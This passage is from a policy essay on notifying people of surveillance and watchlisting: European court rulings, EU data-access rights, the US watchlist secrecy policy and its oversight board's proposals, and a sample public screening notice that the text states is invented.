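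Once surveillance ends, the court lets governments choose between notifying the person and allowing anyone who suspects surveillance to complain to a court without proof. Russia did neither adequately. Its government argued that people who learned of an interception could sue, and that the authorities would then have to justify themselves. But the authorities did not have to tell anyone, and Zakharov replied that people would usually find out only if prosecutors charged them with a crime.

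The European Court of Human Rights seems to have softened its position on notifying people that they were under surveillance. In *Zakharov* it described notification as "inextricably linked" to effective remedies, and later, in *Big Brother Watch*, as "a relevant factor". A country can therefore comply without ever notifying people, if its courts hear complaints from anyone who suspects they were under surveillance.

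Notifying everyone who triggers an alert would make little sense for passenger screening. By the earlier estimate, EU authorities would have to send about 1.9 million letters a year to people whose alerts officers had dismissed, often after a few minutes. A letter to a real attacker would also reveal that officers had looked at their booking and found nothing. A more practical rule would require notice only when an alert had a real consequence, such as questioning or years of data storage, and would allow a delay while an investigation was active. Other passengers could ask whether they had triggered an alert.

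People could use the right of access to police data described earlier. Under the Law Enforcement Directive, this right also covers any available information about where the data came from. The police may refuse access for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but Article 15 allows them to restrict it only as far and for as long as necessary. They must normally tell the person that they have refused and why, but may withhold this too if disclosing it would defeat the purpose of the refusal. According to the directive's recitals, the police should examine each case individually, so a standard refusal for everyone would be hard to justify.

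### Neither confirm nor deny

The US government's general policy is to neither confirm nor deny that someone is on the terrorist watchlist. The main exception is the No Fly List procedure described earlier, which does not cover Tomas.

The policy must also cover people who are not on the list. If officials told them so and stayed silent with everyone else, their silence would confirm that a person was listed. They can protect the secret only by giving everyone the same answer. The burden falls mostly on innocent people, who vastly outnumber real suspects and would benefit from knowing whether they are listed.

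Keeping a listing secret also becomes less useful each time officers single the person out. Suppose about one American in 57,000 is on the list, and officers give an extra check to every listed passenger and a random 5% of all others. Someone who gets the check on four flights in a row then has about a 74% chance of being listed, rising to 98% after five. Real figures would be lower because names and travel patterns also cause repeated checks. A dangerous person might still guess correctly because they know what they have done, while an innocent person could easily blame a namesake or bad luck.

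### The US oversight board's proposals

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board proposed loosening this secrecy in its report on the watchlist, released on 23 January 2025, according to Just Security. It recommended that the government publish annual reports with statistics on the whole watchlist system, and that it tell some US persons whom officers repeatedly screen their watchlist status.

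The Board's model for the annual reports already exists. Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases 12th annual IC transparency report* describes the yearly statistics that US intelligence agencies publish on their use of secret surveillance powers, including letters that demand records from companies. If agencies can publish those counts, they can probably publish how many people they add to the watchlist, remove from it and mistake for someone on it. National totals would not reveal anything about an individual case, though a very detailed breakdown could.

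Beth Williams dissented, and her fellow members Sharon Bradford Franklin and Edward Felten wrote a reply. Notice is the harder of the two proposals to defend. Someone who only suspects they are on the list may remain cautious or uncertain, while an official letter would confirm it and might reveal that agents have connected them with a particular identity. But people whom officers stop on every trip already know that something is wrong, and the government has managed to confirm No Fly listings to some of them for years. Restricting notice to US persons would also limit the risk, since they make up so little of the list.

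Notice would let Tomas stop wondering about namesakes, but without the reasons for his listing he still could not correct the informant's mistake.

The Board soon lost most of its members. According to The Record, the White House had asked Travis LeBlanc and two colleagues to resign by 23 January, the day the report came out, or face dismissal. It did not ask Williams, a Republican. LeBlanc and Felten (2025) sued, arguing in *Complaint* that their removal on 27 January was unlawful. The Board needs at least three members to finalise recommendations or start new inquiries, and Williams is now its only member.

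The Board's earlier work shows what has been lost. Nextgov credits it with a major role in exposing violations of Section 702, a US surveillance law. The FBI has admitted misusing data collected under that law to search for people arrested during the 2020 racial justice protests. An agency's published statistics are far more credible if an independent reader can check them against the secret records.

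### A public notice

An agency could put the most useful figures into one paragraph that every traveller can read. The paragraph should give numbers of people instead of rates, at each stage from the computer's alert to the final result. It should also state that nobody knows how many dangerous people the system missed. National yearly totals are safer than figures for one airport, where a small number might identify someone. The notice below and its figures are invented.

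> **Passenger screening in 2025.** By law, we check the booking of every passenger who flies into or out of the country against police databases and a set of rules. We screened 10 million passengers, and our software flagged 40,000 of them, or 1 in 250. Our officers reviewed every alert and cleared 33,000 people without contacting them. We sent the other 7,000 cases to the police, who took no action in 4,500 and questioned 2,500 people. They released 2,200 of those people without further action and arrested 260, four of them on suspicion of terrorism. The other 40 cases are still open. An arrest does not prove guilt. If police arrest fewer than 1 in 20 of the people questioned because of a type of alert, we stop using that type as a reason to question people. We dropped two types this year. We do not know how many dangerous passengers we failed to flag. We do not publish our detailed rules,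 because people could use them to avoid detection. The data protection authority has inspected them, and its report is on our website, with error rates by sex, age and nationality. If officers stopped you, you can ask us for an explanation and complain to the authority free of charge.
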